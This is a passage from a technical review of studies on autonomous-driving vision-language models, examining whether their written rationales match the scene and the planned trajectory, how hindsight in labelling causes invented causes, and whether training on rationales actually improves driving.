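### What changes when the labelling model sees the future

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, measured the effect of hindsight. They chose 100 scenes in which the car did not just carry on as before, made up of 55 stops, 30 cases of hard braking and 15 sharp turns. Seventy scenes came from Waymo's public data and 30 from an internal collection. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B wrote two rationales for each scene, using the same instructions, 12 video frames, navigation text and information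 about the car's motion, at a temperature of 0 (which minimises random variation). The two prompts differed only in that one included the car's recorded positions over the next five seconds, as text. Neither prompt told the model to justify a known action.

Two annotators independently scored the 200 texts, one at a time, without knowing which version they were reading or what the car did next. They gave each text 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four criteria, which were grounding in the scene, absence of invented facts, specificity and causal coherence. Texts written when the model was shown the future scored lower on all four. The annotators reported severe hallucinations in 50% of ratings for these texts and 29% for the others. A hallucination counted as severe if the model invented an object, event or traffic control that mattered to the decision. In one case, the model invented a sign requiring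 the car to turn.

The annotators then compared the two texts for each scene side by side. In 200 judgements, they preferred the text written without information about the future 121 times (60.5%) and the text written with it 48 times (24%), with 31 ties (15.5%).

Because so little else differed, the future trajectory very likely caused the gap. Huang and colleagues call this effect *trajectory anchoring bias*. A model given a trajectory in which the car turns looks for a reason for the turn, and may invent one. The size of the effect in ordinary traffic is less certain because all the scenes were hard. Hindsight also accounts for only part of the invention, since the rate was still 29% without the future trajectory. The paper calls its total score "causal faithfulness", but human ratings like these measure plausibility.

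The proposed remedy is to reveal trajectories only after the model has committed to a decision. In the first turn, the model reasons from the scene and states a plan, such as slowing to a stop. In the second, it sees six candidate trajectories and picks the one closest to its plan. One candidate approximates the recorded trajectory, so the choice has a checkable answer. Huang and colleagues then train the model by reinforcement learning with this reward:

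reward = (1 if the choice is correct, otherwise 0) × (weighted share of reasoning criteria met)

Another model writes the criteria for each scene in advance, without seeing what happens next. If the reasoning scores 5 out of 6 points, the reward is 0.83 for a correct choice and 0 for an incorrect one.

To isolate the effect of the order, Huang and colleagues also trained models with a reward for the correct choice alone. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly in 76.4% of 500 test scenes when it received the candidates after planning, and in 61.1% when it received them from the start. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 79.0% and 72.3%. Adding the reasoning criteria to the reward raised the larger model's accuracy only to 77.9%, but raised its causal reasoning score, graded by another model, from 0.442 to 0.658.

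The remedy removes the future from the model's input while it reasons, but the recorded trajectory still determines which reasoning earns a reward. A model could therefore learn which reasons tend to accompany the recorded manoeuvre, whether or not the driver acted on those reasons.

### One slowing car, three reasons

Suppose a recorded car slows from 10 metres per second to 3 over four seconds. The video shows a pedestrian approaching a crosswalk, brake lights on the car ahead and a traffic light turning yellow beyond them. Each would justify slowing down, and each fits the recorded speeds equally well. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given reason was the driver's is

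P(reason | record) = P(record | reason) × P(reason) / P(record)

If the record of the car's motion is equally likely under all three reasons, the probability of each reason stays what it was before anyone looked at the record. If drivers in scenes like this slow for the car ahead 50% of the time, for the pedestrian 30% and for the light 20%, a labeller's best strategy is to write "because the car ahead is braking" every time, which is wrong in half the cases.

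Voting among labellers does not help if they all rely on the same expectations. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) acknowledges that recorded motion does not by itself determine the driver's intent. It generates several candidate reasons for the same motion and keeps the one with the most agreement. In this example, all the candidates could give the car ahead as the reason and still be wrong half the time.

Later footage might help a labeller work out why the driver acted. If the car speeds up as soon as the pedestrian reaches the far kerb, although the car ahead is still braking, the pedestrian is the likelier reason. A labeller who never sees the later footage loses this evidence, so deciding whether to show it is harder than the Deferred Exposure results alone suggest. A labeller can give reasons for what a car should do in the scene without seeing what happens next, but needs to know at least the manoeuvre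 to explain what this driver did. Knowing the manoeuvre, however, tempts the labeller to invent a cause.

Carefully checking a label can establish that the car slowed, that the pedestrian was there and that a pedestrian in that position is a good reason to slow, but not that the driver slowed because of the pedestrian. Developers can automate parts of this check. In *Commit2Drive* (2026), rules generate the labels and a vision-language model reviews them without being given their source. When the model flagged keeping speed towards a red light as illegal, the developers corrected the rule and regenerated the labels.

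Gemini 3.1 Pro had access to the future trajectory when it wrote the decision labels in *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Human experts agreed with 84.69% of the labels before correction. The paper calls them "future-grounded explanations" and says that they are not recovered driver intentions. Even a label that did recover the driver's intention would describe the driver rather than the network trained on it.

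### What imperfect labels can still teach

NVIDIA replies in *Alpamayo-R1* that labels don't have to be perfect to be useful, and doubts that 100% agreement on causes is a well-defined goal. There is a good argument for the first claim. If a car slows in exactly the same way in two recordings, once for a pedestrian and once for the car ahead, a model trained only on trajectories has the same target in both. If the labels say "yield to the pedestrian" and "follow the lead vehicle", the model also has to learn what distinguishes the two scenes. That could help later, when the car ahead drives off and the pedestrian is still crossing.

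The benefit depends on what kind of errors the labels contain. Occasional random mistakes matter less as the dataset grows, but systematic ones don't average out. If the labelling model regularly produced rationales that attributed turns to nonexistent signs, the VLA would learn to do the same.

In *nuReasoning*, adding reasoning labels to training improved planning even when the model wrote no text while driving, which offers some support for NVIDIA's view.

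## Whether the text matches the scene and the manoeuvre

Researchers can check a trained model's rationales without altering anything, by comparing the text with the objects on the road and with the trajectory. If the text includes a pedestrian who isn't there, or describes a stop when the trajectory keeps going, the explanation is wrong regardless of how the text and the action are causally related.

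### Objects in the text and objects on the road

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, compared Alpamayo-R1's rationales with both the scene and the manoeuvre. They ran the model three times, with different random seeds, on each of 100 clips of real driving from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's public dataset. This produced 300 rationales, each with a trajectory. They then used a keyword search to sort the contents of each rationale into ten categories of object and ten of action.

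To score the objects, they used automatically generated 3D labels from within half a second of the prediction:

entity fidelity = (objects mentioned and present) / (objects mentioned, or present and relevant)

Suppose a pedestrian, a car ahead and a car in the next lane are within range. The rationale "Slow down for the pedestrian" mentions one of the three, so it scores 1/3. If it also mentioned a nonexistent cyclist, it would score 1/4.

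*Action fidelity* is 1 if the trajectory matches the stated action and 0 if it doesn't. A stop matches if the final speed is below 0.5 metres per second, and a turn matches if the vehicle moves more than 1 metre sideways in the stated direction.

Over the 282 runs with usable object labels, entity fidelity averaged 35.3% and action fidelity 49.6%. The paper's headline figure, an overall fidelity of 42.5%, is the mean of the two. The paper counts 25 invented objects, a rate of 8.9%, and 94 scenes in which the text left out a pedestrian. These "scenes" are evidently runs, since 94 is a third of 282, and one clip can account for up to three of them.

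The entity score is low partly because of the format. NVIDIA trained the model to write one sentence naming the causes of a decision, but the formula penalises every relevant object the sentence omits. Relevance depends only on position. A pedestrian counts if they are within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and within 15 metres to either side, even if they are on the pavement and the car has already passed them. Some of the 94 omissions may have been dangerous, but the count doesn't show how many.

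The automatic labels cover only automobiles, people, trailers and trams, so they can't show whether a red light or a traffic cone was present. They can also make a rationale seem more accurate than it is. When the text mentioned a lead vehicle, the labels included one 98.1% of the time, but any vehicle in front and less than 4 metres to the side counted, which can include a car in the next lane.

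Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, found this mistake in a rationale Alpamayo 1.5 generated about keeping its distance from a lead vehicle, when the vehicle was in the adjacent lane. They judged 150 of the model's rationales by hand, using simulated reconstructions of real drives, and did not look at the trajectory at this stage. To pass, a rationale had to cite only things the images supported, propose a safe manoeuvre and justify it. Fifty of the 150 failed, 43 of them at least partly because they cited something the images did not support.

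Rationales about keeping the lane passed in 61 of 75 cases and those about following another vehicle in 40 of 52, but those about changing lanes passed in only 16 of 42 and those about yielding in 3 of 8. The text was therefore least reliable for decisions that depend on lane layout or on whether there is a gap. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the overall failure rate of one third is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. A single annotator labelled most of the scenes.

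### Scenes with one object that matters

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber AV Labs built scenes with only one relevant object, so they didn't have to decide which objects were relevant. Their benchmark, VLADriveBench, uses the CARLA driving simulator. Each scene contains either a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign, in clear weather and with no other traffic. ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 each drove every scenario three times. Three language models labelled the rationales by majority vote, and their labels almost always matched a person's on a sample of 200.

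ORION's outputs described things that were not there far more often than those of the two Alpamayo models. With a pedestrian in the car's lane, 50% to 72% of ORION's outputs contained such an error, depending on the distance, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. These figures exclude a nonexistent car 30 metres ahead, which appeared in ORION's outputs so regularly that Nguyen and colleagues filtered it out.

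Within 10 metres of a red light, ORION's text mentioned the light in 85.5% of cases, but gave the right colour in only 54% of those.

ORION's answers also contradicted each other in 14.3% of 126 manually checked outputs, compared with less than 0.2% for Alpamayo. In one output from an empty road, ORION listed a stationary car directly ahead and then recommended keeping speed, partly because of "the absence of other vehicles". Format probably explains some of the difference, since ORION writes three answers that can conflict, while Alpamayo usually writes one sentence. Unfamiliarity with the simulator doesn't explain ORION's higher rate, because ORION was trained on data from CARLA, while Alpamayo was trained on data from real roads.

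### The same clip, a different sentence

Mayumu and colleagues got different text from Alpamayo-R1 on 88 of their 100 clips when they changed only the random seed. They conclude that the model samples its reasoning from a broad distribution and does not derive it deterministically from the scene. The same is true of most language models, and the variation is weak evidence that the rationales are wrong. Different texts can have much the same content, as "Slow down for the lead vehicle" and "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" do.

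The totals also show that the model reuses texts across clips. If 88 clips had at least two texts each and the other 12 had one, there were at least 188 clip-text pairs. The set contained only 158 distinct texts, so some must have appeared with more than one clip.

A change in the substance of an answer would be more serious. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models used as driving assistants gave different answers after minor changes to their input, and that some responses were close to random guessing.

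### Whether the car does what the text announces

Alpamayo-R1's trajectory stopped in 62.1% of the runs where its rationale included a plan to stop, and slowed in 69.0% of the runs where its rationale included a plan to slow. In 50 of the 78 mismatches that Mayumu and colleagues found, the trajectory continued despite a plan in the text to stop or slow down.

In some of the failed stops, the car may still have been braking when the trajectory ended. Alpamayo's trajectory covers 6.4 seconds. A car that starts at 15 metres per second and brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared is still moving at 2.2 metres per second after that time. It would stop about a second later, but the 0.5-metre rule counts it as not stopping. The paper doesn't report the final speeds in the failed cases, so it is unclear how many were like this.

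The paper also gives a mean consistency score of 0.483 between text and trajectory, which is hard to reconcile with its results for single manoeuvres, all above 60%. It gives no formula for the score, so the single-manoeuvre results are easier to interpret.

Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement at each moment instead of at the end of a trajectory. They assigned the text to one or more of three classes (accelerate, maintain, decelerate), did the same for the speed the planner requested next, and counted agreement if the two shared a class. The table gives some of the results, with the hallucination rate for the same scene and distance.

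| Scene and distance | ORION: hallucination / agreement | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in lane, over 20 m | 71.8% / 99% | 20.8% / 100% | 19.4% / 100% |
| Pedestrian crossing, under 10 m | 32.2% / 92% | 2.3% / 40% | 4.4% / 47% |
| Stopped car in lane, 10–20 m | 0% / 92% | 0% / 64% | 0% / 13% |
| Red light, under 10 m | 13.7% / 77% | 6.2% / 87% | 3.9% / 96% |

ORION's text matched its planned manoeuvre at least 74% of the time in every scene, even where more than half of its outputs contained made-up details. Alpamayo 1.5 described the stopped car without made-up details, but its text matched its planned manoeuvre only 13% of the time at medium range.

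Timing explains much of Alpamayo's low agreement. The Alpamayo models brake early and are already moving slowly well before they reach the obstacle, but the text is still about slowing down. Suppose the car has slowed from 8 metres per second to 2.5 and the rationale is still "Slow down for the pedestrian", which the scoring rules translate as "decelerate". If the planned speed is now 2.48 metres per second, the rules allow "maintain" or "decelerate", so the plan agrees with the text, but if it is 2.52, they allow "maintain" or "accelerate", so it disagrees. This difference of 0.04 metres per second changes the score, even though the rationale fairly describes what the car has been doing for the past few seconds.

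Human judges can allow for this. Yu and colleagues took the 100 rationales that had passed their first check and used the video and an overhead view of each trajectory to judge whether it matched the stated manoeuvre. It did in 74 cases. This is probably the best available estimate for Alpamayo 1.5, though it covers only rationales already judged sound.

They also tried to automate the comparison with fixed rules, using a dictionary of 200 phrases for the text and thresholds for the trajectory. The rules found only 9 of the 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms. Mayumu and colleagues used a similar method, keyword matching, which is a reason to treat the fidelity figures for Alpamayo-R1 as rough.

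### Qwen-Drive-1.0

In *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen team report the same kind of mismatch in their own driving model. They acknowledge that the trajectory "does not always adhere to the textual rationale", but they don't say how often this happens. The model pairs a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with a separate planner that, as in Alpamayo, can access the stored states of the rationale.

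The mismatch occurs even though the developers screened the training rationales for agreement with the manoeuvre. A larger Qwen model wrote each rationale from a summary of the manoeuvre that a rule-based program had derived from the car's recorded future motion. Other models then checked the stated manoeuvre against the recorded trajectory and rejected text that revealed what happened later. But the planner's training objective scored only the trajectory, and 75.8% of its training samples had no rationale, so the planner had to learn to drive without the text.

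*Qwen-Drive-1.0* describes a further difficulty with causes that act on different time scales. A red light 20 metres ahead calls for gradual braking, and a child who appears 5 metres ahead for an immediate response. When two such causes occur together, the model does not consistently pick the one that governs the decision. The car's action over the next second or two may then not match the cause given in the text, even if the general trend is right. This is a fault in the explanation itself, unlike the scoring problem with Alpamayo's early braking.

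Having the model write a rationale raised its score on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark, from 87.8 to 88.2 out of 100. The developers caution that part of this gain may come from extra internal information the planner receives through the generated text.

### Left and right

Findings in this literature conflict most directly on sideways movement. Mayumu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-R1's driving always matched its text when the stated plan was to keep its lane or nudge to one side (a small sideways shift, usually to give something more room). Manalu and colleagues found that the side stated in the text matched the side the model moved to hardly more often than chance.

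Manalu and colleagues studied four models, all run from the released weights. They tested ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, the two Alpamayo models on 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, and AutoVLA on both sets, normally with three random seeds. Most of their experiments alter the text or the images. In the one experiment that alters neither, a language model sorted the rationales into left, straight and right. For those labelled left or right, the researchers checked whether the trajectory ended on the side given in the text.

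| Model and dataset | Ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" end points |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not reported |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |

ORION's text contained too few mentions of left or right to give a result. Swapped left and right coordinates cannot explain the Alpamayo figures, since reversing the sides would only change 71 of 155 to 84 of 155.

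The two studies tested Alpamayo-R1 on the same dataset, so the conflict probably comes from how they measured agreement. Mayumu and colleagues publish rules for stopping, slowing and turning, but none for nudging or keeping the lane, the two actions with perfect scores. A rule that accepted any small sideways movement as a nudge, whatever its direction, would pass nearly every trajectory. The 100% score for nudging is therefore weak evidence that the model moves to the side it names.

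The KAIST measure has the opposite weakness. Manalu and colleagues describe no minimum distance, so an end point 5 centimetres to the left would count as left. They also look only at the end of the trajectory. A car that moves half a metre left to pass a parked truck may be back in the middle of its lane 6.4 seconds later, and the measure would miss this move.

Bends in the road matter even more. The paper mentions no correction for them, and over a distance d, a bend of radius R carries the car sideways by about

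sideways shift ≈ d² / (2R)

A bend in the road can hide a half-metre nudge in the other direction. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. Over that distance, a bend with a radius of 500 metres moves the car's end point about 4 metres to the side, and a bend with a radius of 2 kilometres, which a driver would hardly notice, still moves it about 1 metre.

In a real example from Yu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", and its trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. By the KAIST measure, this is a contradiction. But the lane curved right, and the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which matches the text. Giving language-model judges the car's position in its lane as well as the raw coordinates corrected false alarms on 21 of the 100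 pairs. On 16 of those, the two ways of measuring sideways movement differed by at least a metre.

Curvature probably does not explain everything. If roads bend left about as often as right, bends add scatter to both groups, but the "left" trajectories should still end somewhat further left on average. A median gap of 0.01 metres suggests that many of the nudges were over by the end of the trajectory, that the scatter happened to cancel the difference, or that the model often did not do what it wrote. The last explanation certainly applies to some cases, since human judges who could see the road found mismatches in Alpamayo 1.5 too.

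AutoVLA's high score is not directly comparable either. A median gap of 7 metres suggests large manoeuvres, such as turns at junctions, and the end point is a good measure for these. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, and its text and trajectory can both follow that instruction without either depending on the other.

Neither 100% nor 49% is a good estimate of how often Alpamayo-R1 moves to the side it names. A better test would measure each trajectory relative to its lane, at the point of greatest displacement instead of the end point.

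### Agreement without a connection

Better measurement would still leave the causal question open, since agreement can also be high in a common cause structure. Suppose one network writes the text and another, unconnected to it, plans the trajectory. Each responds correctly to the presence or absence of a pedestrian 95% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

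0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The agreement is 90.5%, and improving both networks would raise it further without connecting them.

ORION's text seems to agree with its trajectory without determining it. ORION had the most consistent agreement of the three models on VLADriveBench, but when Nguyen and colleagues replaced its text, the trajectory did not respond to the meaning of the new words. They attribute the agreement to the text and trajectory responding independently to the same visual input.

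Mayumu and colleagues propose a formal criterion that has the same problem. They suggest that in a perfectly faithful model, I(R; T | X) should be close to zero, where R is the rationale, T the trajectory and X the input. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the text helps to predict the trajectory when the scene is already known. It is exactly zero for the two unconnected networks, so they would pass. If a model's text controls the trajectory and varies with the random seed, the trajectory varies with the text, so the quantity is above zero and the model would fail.

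Low agreement doesn't show that the text has no influence, either. A rationale might make the car brake harder, which would change the trajectory but leave it in the "decelerate" class. Alpamayo 1.5 scored lower than ORION on agreement in several scenes, but it was the model whose trajectory responded to the meaning of the text when it was replaced.

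## Training models with and without rationales

Developers who say that rationales improve driving usually cite the driving scores of two models trained on the same recordings. One model learns to output a rationale and a trajectory, and the other learns to output only a trajectory. If the first model scores higher, this may be because it reasons about the scene in words first, but learning to write rationales can also improve a model in ways that don't depend on the text it writes while driving.

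Let A be the score of a model that learned from rationales and writes one before each trajectory. Let B be the score of the same model when it writes nothing, and C the score of a model that learned from trajectories alone. Then

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

A − B is the effect of having the text while driving, and B − C is the effect of having learned to write it. If the text is a mediator, any benefit from it is included in A − B, but comparing A with C gives only the sum of the two effects. A − B may also include effects that don't depend on the meaning of the words, such as the effect of the extra computation that generating them allows.

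### Gains in EMMA and Alpamayo-R1

In October 2024, Hwang and colleagues reported that EMMA planned 6.7% better with its rationale than without it. They used Waymo's internal dataset of 24 million driving scenarios and also trained versions with only some parts of the rationale.

| Parts of the rationale | Improvement over trajectory alone |
|---|---|
| Scene description | 0.0% |
| Critical objects | 1.5% |
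| Driving decision | 3.0% |
| Critical objects and decision | 5.7% |
| Critical objects, their behaviour and decision | 6.7% |

The description of weather, traffic and road made no difference, while the part of the rationale closest to the action helped most. The decision label comes from the recorded path, so a model that learns to predict the label first splits a hard prediction into two easier ones. That could explain some of the gain even if the model doesn't reason about causes.

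The gain also varied with the model's earlier training. In another comparison by Hwang and colleagues, the rationale reduced EMMA's error five seconds ahead from 0.681 to 0.664 metres, or 2.5%. For a version first trained on the large internal dataset, the error fell from 0.610 to 0.543 metres, or 11%.

NVIDIA published a similar comparison in *Alpamayo-R1* in November 2025. It fine-tuned one pretrained model in three ways: on trajectories alone, on trajectories with short action labels, and on trajectories with full Chain of Causation rationales. The table gives the error in metres over six seconds, measured between the human driver's path and the closest of six trajectories sampled from the model.

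| Model size and test | Trajectory only | With action labels | With rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, no route given | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| 3 billion, no route given | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 billion, route given | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| 0.5 billion, route given, hard scenes | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

Rationales gave the lowest error in every row, and the paper highlights the 12% gain on hard scenes. Action labels, which give no reasons, produced about half of that gain (0.066 of 0.126 metres). With the larger model, action labels accounted for more than two thirds of the gain, but with the smaller model and no route, they slightly increased the error.

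NVIDIA also tested the trajectory-only and rationale models in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. The car left the road in 17% of scenarios without rationales and in 11% with them, with error ranges of 3 and 2 percentage points. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. The paper presents this as a 25% reduction, but the error ranges are again 3 and 2 percentage points, and a drop of one percentage point is less than one scenario in 75. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When NVIDIA counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the distance hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres.

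The lower off-road rate and the smaller errors are reasonable evidence that training on rationales improved the driving. But the rationale model also wrote its rationales during these tests, so the tests measure A − C.

### How learning to write can help by itself

Suppose a network turns camera images into shared features, from which one part writes the rationale and another computes the trajectory. Training penalises errors in both outputs, so it adjusts the shared features to reduce both. To write "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk", the network needs features that distinguish a pedestrian from a mailbox, and the trajectory part can use the same features to brake in time. Training on rationales can therefore improve the driving even if the trajectory part never receives the rationale.

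The *nuReasoning* experiments, first published in May 2026, tested such an arrangement. Huang and colleagues built a model, nuVLA, whose trajectory decoder receives features of the images and driving instructions but none of the generated text. They trained several versions with the same architecture and clips, varying only the reasoning labels, and switched text generation off for the main tests. Without reasoning labels, nuVLA scored 64.98 out of 100. With labels about space, decisions and counterfactual actions, it scored 73.09, and its average distance from the human path fell from 1.937 to 1.555 metres. The whole 8.1-point gain is therefore B − C.

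Purely spatial labels, such as the positions and speeds of other road users, raised the score to 70.64, and labels that explained the driving decision raised it to 70.91. Learning to describe the scene precisely helped about as much as learning to give reasons, although EMMA had gained nothing from its broader descriptions of weather and traffic.

Huang and colleagues also trained a variant that wrote out its decision and reasoning and passed them to the trajectory decoder. It scored 70.23, slightly below the 70.91 of the silent model with the same type of labels, and took 1,712 milliseconds per sample instead of 202. The writing variant beat the trajectory-only model by more than 5 points, but the silent model's score shows that training on the labels was enough to produce that gain. Without the silent model, the comparison could have led a reader to credit the written reasoning. Because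 the writing variant was trained separately, the 0.68-point difference between it and the silent model only approximates A − B.

EMMA's 6.7% gain may have a similar origin, since the model did about as well when it output the waypoints before the rationale. If the gain remains with that order, it cannot come from conditioning the trajectory on the text. Alpamayo-R1 could benefit in the same way, because its action expert uses image states computed by a backbone that has learned to write rationales.

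### Shortcuts from the car's own motion

A benchmark is a poor test of reasoning if a model can score well on it without camera images. In the comparison by Hwang and colleagues on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, EMMA without rationales had an average error of 0.32 metres over three seconds. Ego-MLP, a small network that receives data about the car's own motion but no camera images, had an error of 0.35 metres.

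This is *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a pattern that predicts the right answer in its data but is not what the task is meant to test. Here the pattern is the car's recent motion. A model can extend that motion without detecting, for example, the red light that made the driver brake.

In *Drive-R1*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) identify the same shortcut in vision-language models that plan from driving history, and report that the models' reasoning does not match their planned motion. They train their own model on long and short rationales, then use reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the predicted trajectories and high-level actions, to favour reasoning that helps planning. Drive-R1 outperformed earlier models on nuScenes and on DriveLM's nuScenes data. This doesn't establish that the shortcut is gone, since Ego-MLP also does well on nuScenes.

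### The DriveMind experiments

The most extensive training comparison is by Song and colleagues, published in October 2025. They built their dataset, DriveMind, from roughly 50,000 samples in nuPlan, a collection of real drives. Each sample contains images, text inputs and a rationale. The text inputs cover the car's current state (such as its speed), its past positions and its navigation goal. GPT-4.1 wrote the rationales and was given the outcome. The dataset keeps these three parts separate, so they could remove each one and train a new model on what was left.

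The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested each version on 200 scenarios from each of 14 types. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort and following traffic rules, and falls to zero after serious failures. The open-loop score measures how closely the trajectory matches the human driver's. Both scores below use a three-second horizon.

| Rationale | Images | Text inputs about the car | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
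|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All | 92.38 | 92.56 |
| No | Yes | All | 92.60 | 92.58 |
| No | No | All | 92.54 | 92.92 |
| Yes | Yes | No past positions | 87.93 | 82.82 |
| Yes | Yes | Navigation goal only | 81.32 | 57.70 |
| Yes | Yes | None | 79.19 | 54.56 |

The model without images or a rationale scored as well as the complete one, including on hard scenarios such as turns. Song and colleagues found the same pattern with a second base model, LLaVA-1.6, which scored 91.32 in closed loop with images and rationales and 92.87 with neither. OmniDrive, which they trained on the parts of the rationale as separate tasks, scored 92.47, but only 79.69 without the text inputs.

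The complete model, which includes the rationale, collided slightly less often than the model with images and no rationale (2.15% of cases against 2.55%). If each scenario counts once, this is a difference of about 11 collisions in 2,800 scenarios, which could easily be due to chance.

Song and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on 1,000 new samples, with rewards for accurate positions, accurate speeds and the correct output format. The complete model's closed-loop score fell slightly, from 92.38 to 91.74. The same training raised the score of the original Qwen model, which had no driving fine-tuning, from 36.99 to 84.51. When that model received no text inputs about the car, its score rose only to 55.44. Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthened the shortcut. But none of the rewards depended on whether the trajectory followed the rationale, so this was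 a weak test of whether reinforcement learning can connect the two.

### Attention and altered speeds

Song and colleagues measured the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much the network draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. While the model generated the trajectory, 27.0% of the attention in the final layer went to the text inputs about the car, 19.4% to the rationale and 1.8% to the images. They take this as evidence that the trajectory depends mainly on the text inputs.

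But 19.4% is a substantial share, and in the middle layers the rationale received more attention than the text inputs did (21.1% against 17.9%). More fundamentally, attention does not measure causal influence. An attention layer computes a weighted sum,

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where aⱼ is the weight on token j and vⱼ is a vector computed from that token's stored state. A large weight has little effect on the trajectory if later layers ignore what the vector contributes, and a small weight can be decisive. As with Alpamayo's stored states, the model may also draw on the state of a word for information about the images or the car's speed and ignore the word itself.

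Song and colleagues also altered the trained models' text inputs, in one test adding a false sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed. In the later version of the paper, this moved the end point of the trajectory by an average of 5.89 metres over 300 scenarios (8.71 metres in the October 2025 version). A real sideways velocity of that size would make a car travelling at 10 metres per second drift 3 metres in three seconds. On average, the model's end point moved 2.17 times as far as the real drift would have. The end point from GPT-4o, which had no driving fine-tuning, moved 2.55 metres, or 1.35 times the drift.

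They argue that a planner that used the images and its reasoning would correct for the false velocity. This is only partly convincing, because a planner ought to give weight to the car's measured speed, and camera views from a single moment provide little basis for overriding it. The size of the overreaction suggests that the model handles unusual inputs badly, but it is little evidence about the rationale.

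In a second, more direct test of the rationale, Song and colleagues mirrored the car's past positions, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right, but kept the car's current state unchanged. The planned manoeuvre also switched sides. Yet in every output they inspected from the model trained with reinforcement learning, the rationale still supported the original direction. The text alone therefore did not determine the trajectory in these silent failures, though it may have had some influence that the altered history outweighed.

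### How far the decoupling hypothesis holds

From these results, Song and colleagues propose the *Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*, which holds that current training produces models that plan mainly from the text inputs about the car, and that the rationale is a byproduct rather than a causal mediator. These two claims need different evidence.

On nuPlan, the evidence for the first part is strong, because a model that scores as well without seeing the road as another does with images must be getting its score from the text inputs. The collapse in score without those inputs is less informative, because the images don't show how fast the car is moving. In three seconds, a car covers 15 metres at 5 metres per second and 45 metres at 15 metres per second, so any planner that doesn't know its speed will make large errors, however well it reasons.

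The main comparison also lacks the most useful model for this question, one trained on images without the text inputs or a rationale. If that model scored well below 79.19, the rationale would be helping once the shortcut was gone. Without that model, the table shows only that rationales don't improve the score when an easier source of information is available.

The second part of the hypothesis is about what happens inside one model. As Manalu and colleagues object, comparing separately trained models cannot show whether a particular model's trajectory depends on the content of its own rationale. One model could learn to stop directly from the car's deceleration, while another could learn to write "stop" and then act on that word. Both would get the same score, although the text mediates the action only in the second. Lanham and colleagues found this second pattern on LogiQA, where the text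 improved accuracy little but the answers depended heavily on it.

The later version of the DriveMind paper partly answers the objection with an intervention on the complete model. Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision in the model's rationale with an incompatible one from another scenario, kept the images the same, and let the model generate the trajectory. The closed-loop score was 92.17, compared with 92.38 for the original decision. This is better evidence for decoupling than any of the training comparisons because it involves only one model.

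Still, the intervention replaced only the decision in the rationale, and its effect was measured by a score instead of by how far the trajectory moved. The scores tolerate deviation, so in open loop a trajectory that stayed 5 metres from the human driver's at every point would lose no marks for distance. Replacing the images with those of a contradictory scene also left the closed-loop score almost unchanged, at 92.27. Song and colleagues cite this as evidence that the model ignores the images and that the benchmark rewards extrapolation. If so, the benchmark is also poorly suited to detecting the text's influence, because a rationale could matter most in scenes where the car has to do something its recent motion doesn't predict.

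*CORAL*, a Princeton thesis (Shi, 2026), made the comparison on such scenes, using a Waymo dataset of rare, safety-critical situations. Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B with and without rationales, then applied reinforcement learning to both versions. The version with rationales scored 7.96 on the Rater Feedback Score, which was both the reward and the test metric, and the version without them scored 7.97. Rationales made supervised training converge faster and reach a lower loss, but the trajectories were no better. The loss may be lower partly because stock phrases are easier to predict than coordinates. The result makes it less likely that DriveMind's null finding is peculiar to nuPlan, because the scenes are difficult and the score does not simply measure distance from one recorded drive. It conflicts with NVIDIA's largest gains, which also came on hard scenes, but the two studies differ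 in their models, labels, amount of data and final training stage, so the cause is unclear.

### Removing the text from a trained model

Measuring A − B requires a single trained model that drives with and without its rationale. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of rare driving situations, reports this test for four models. Without their reasoning, Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA planned slightly better and OneVL slightly worse. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), removing the rationale also barely changed the trajectories of both tested models as long as they still had the images and ego history.

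The text these models write at test time therefore adds little or nothing to planning quality. The gains in the *Alpamayo-R1* paper are for smaller models than the released ones, but if the released models also benefited from training on rationales, B − C probably accounts for most of that benefit.

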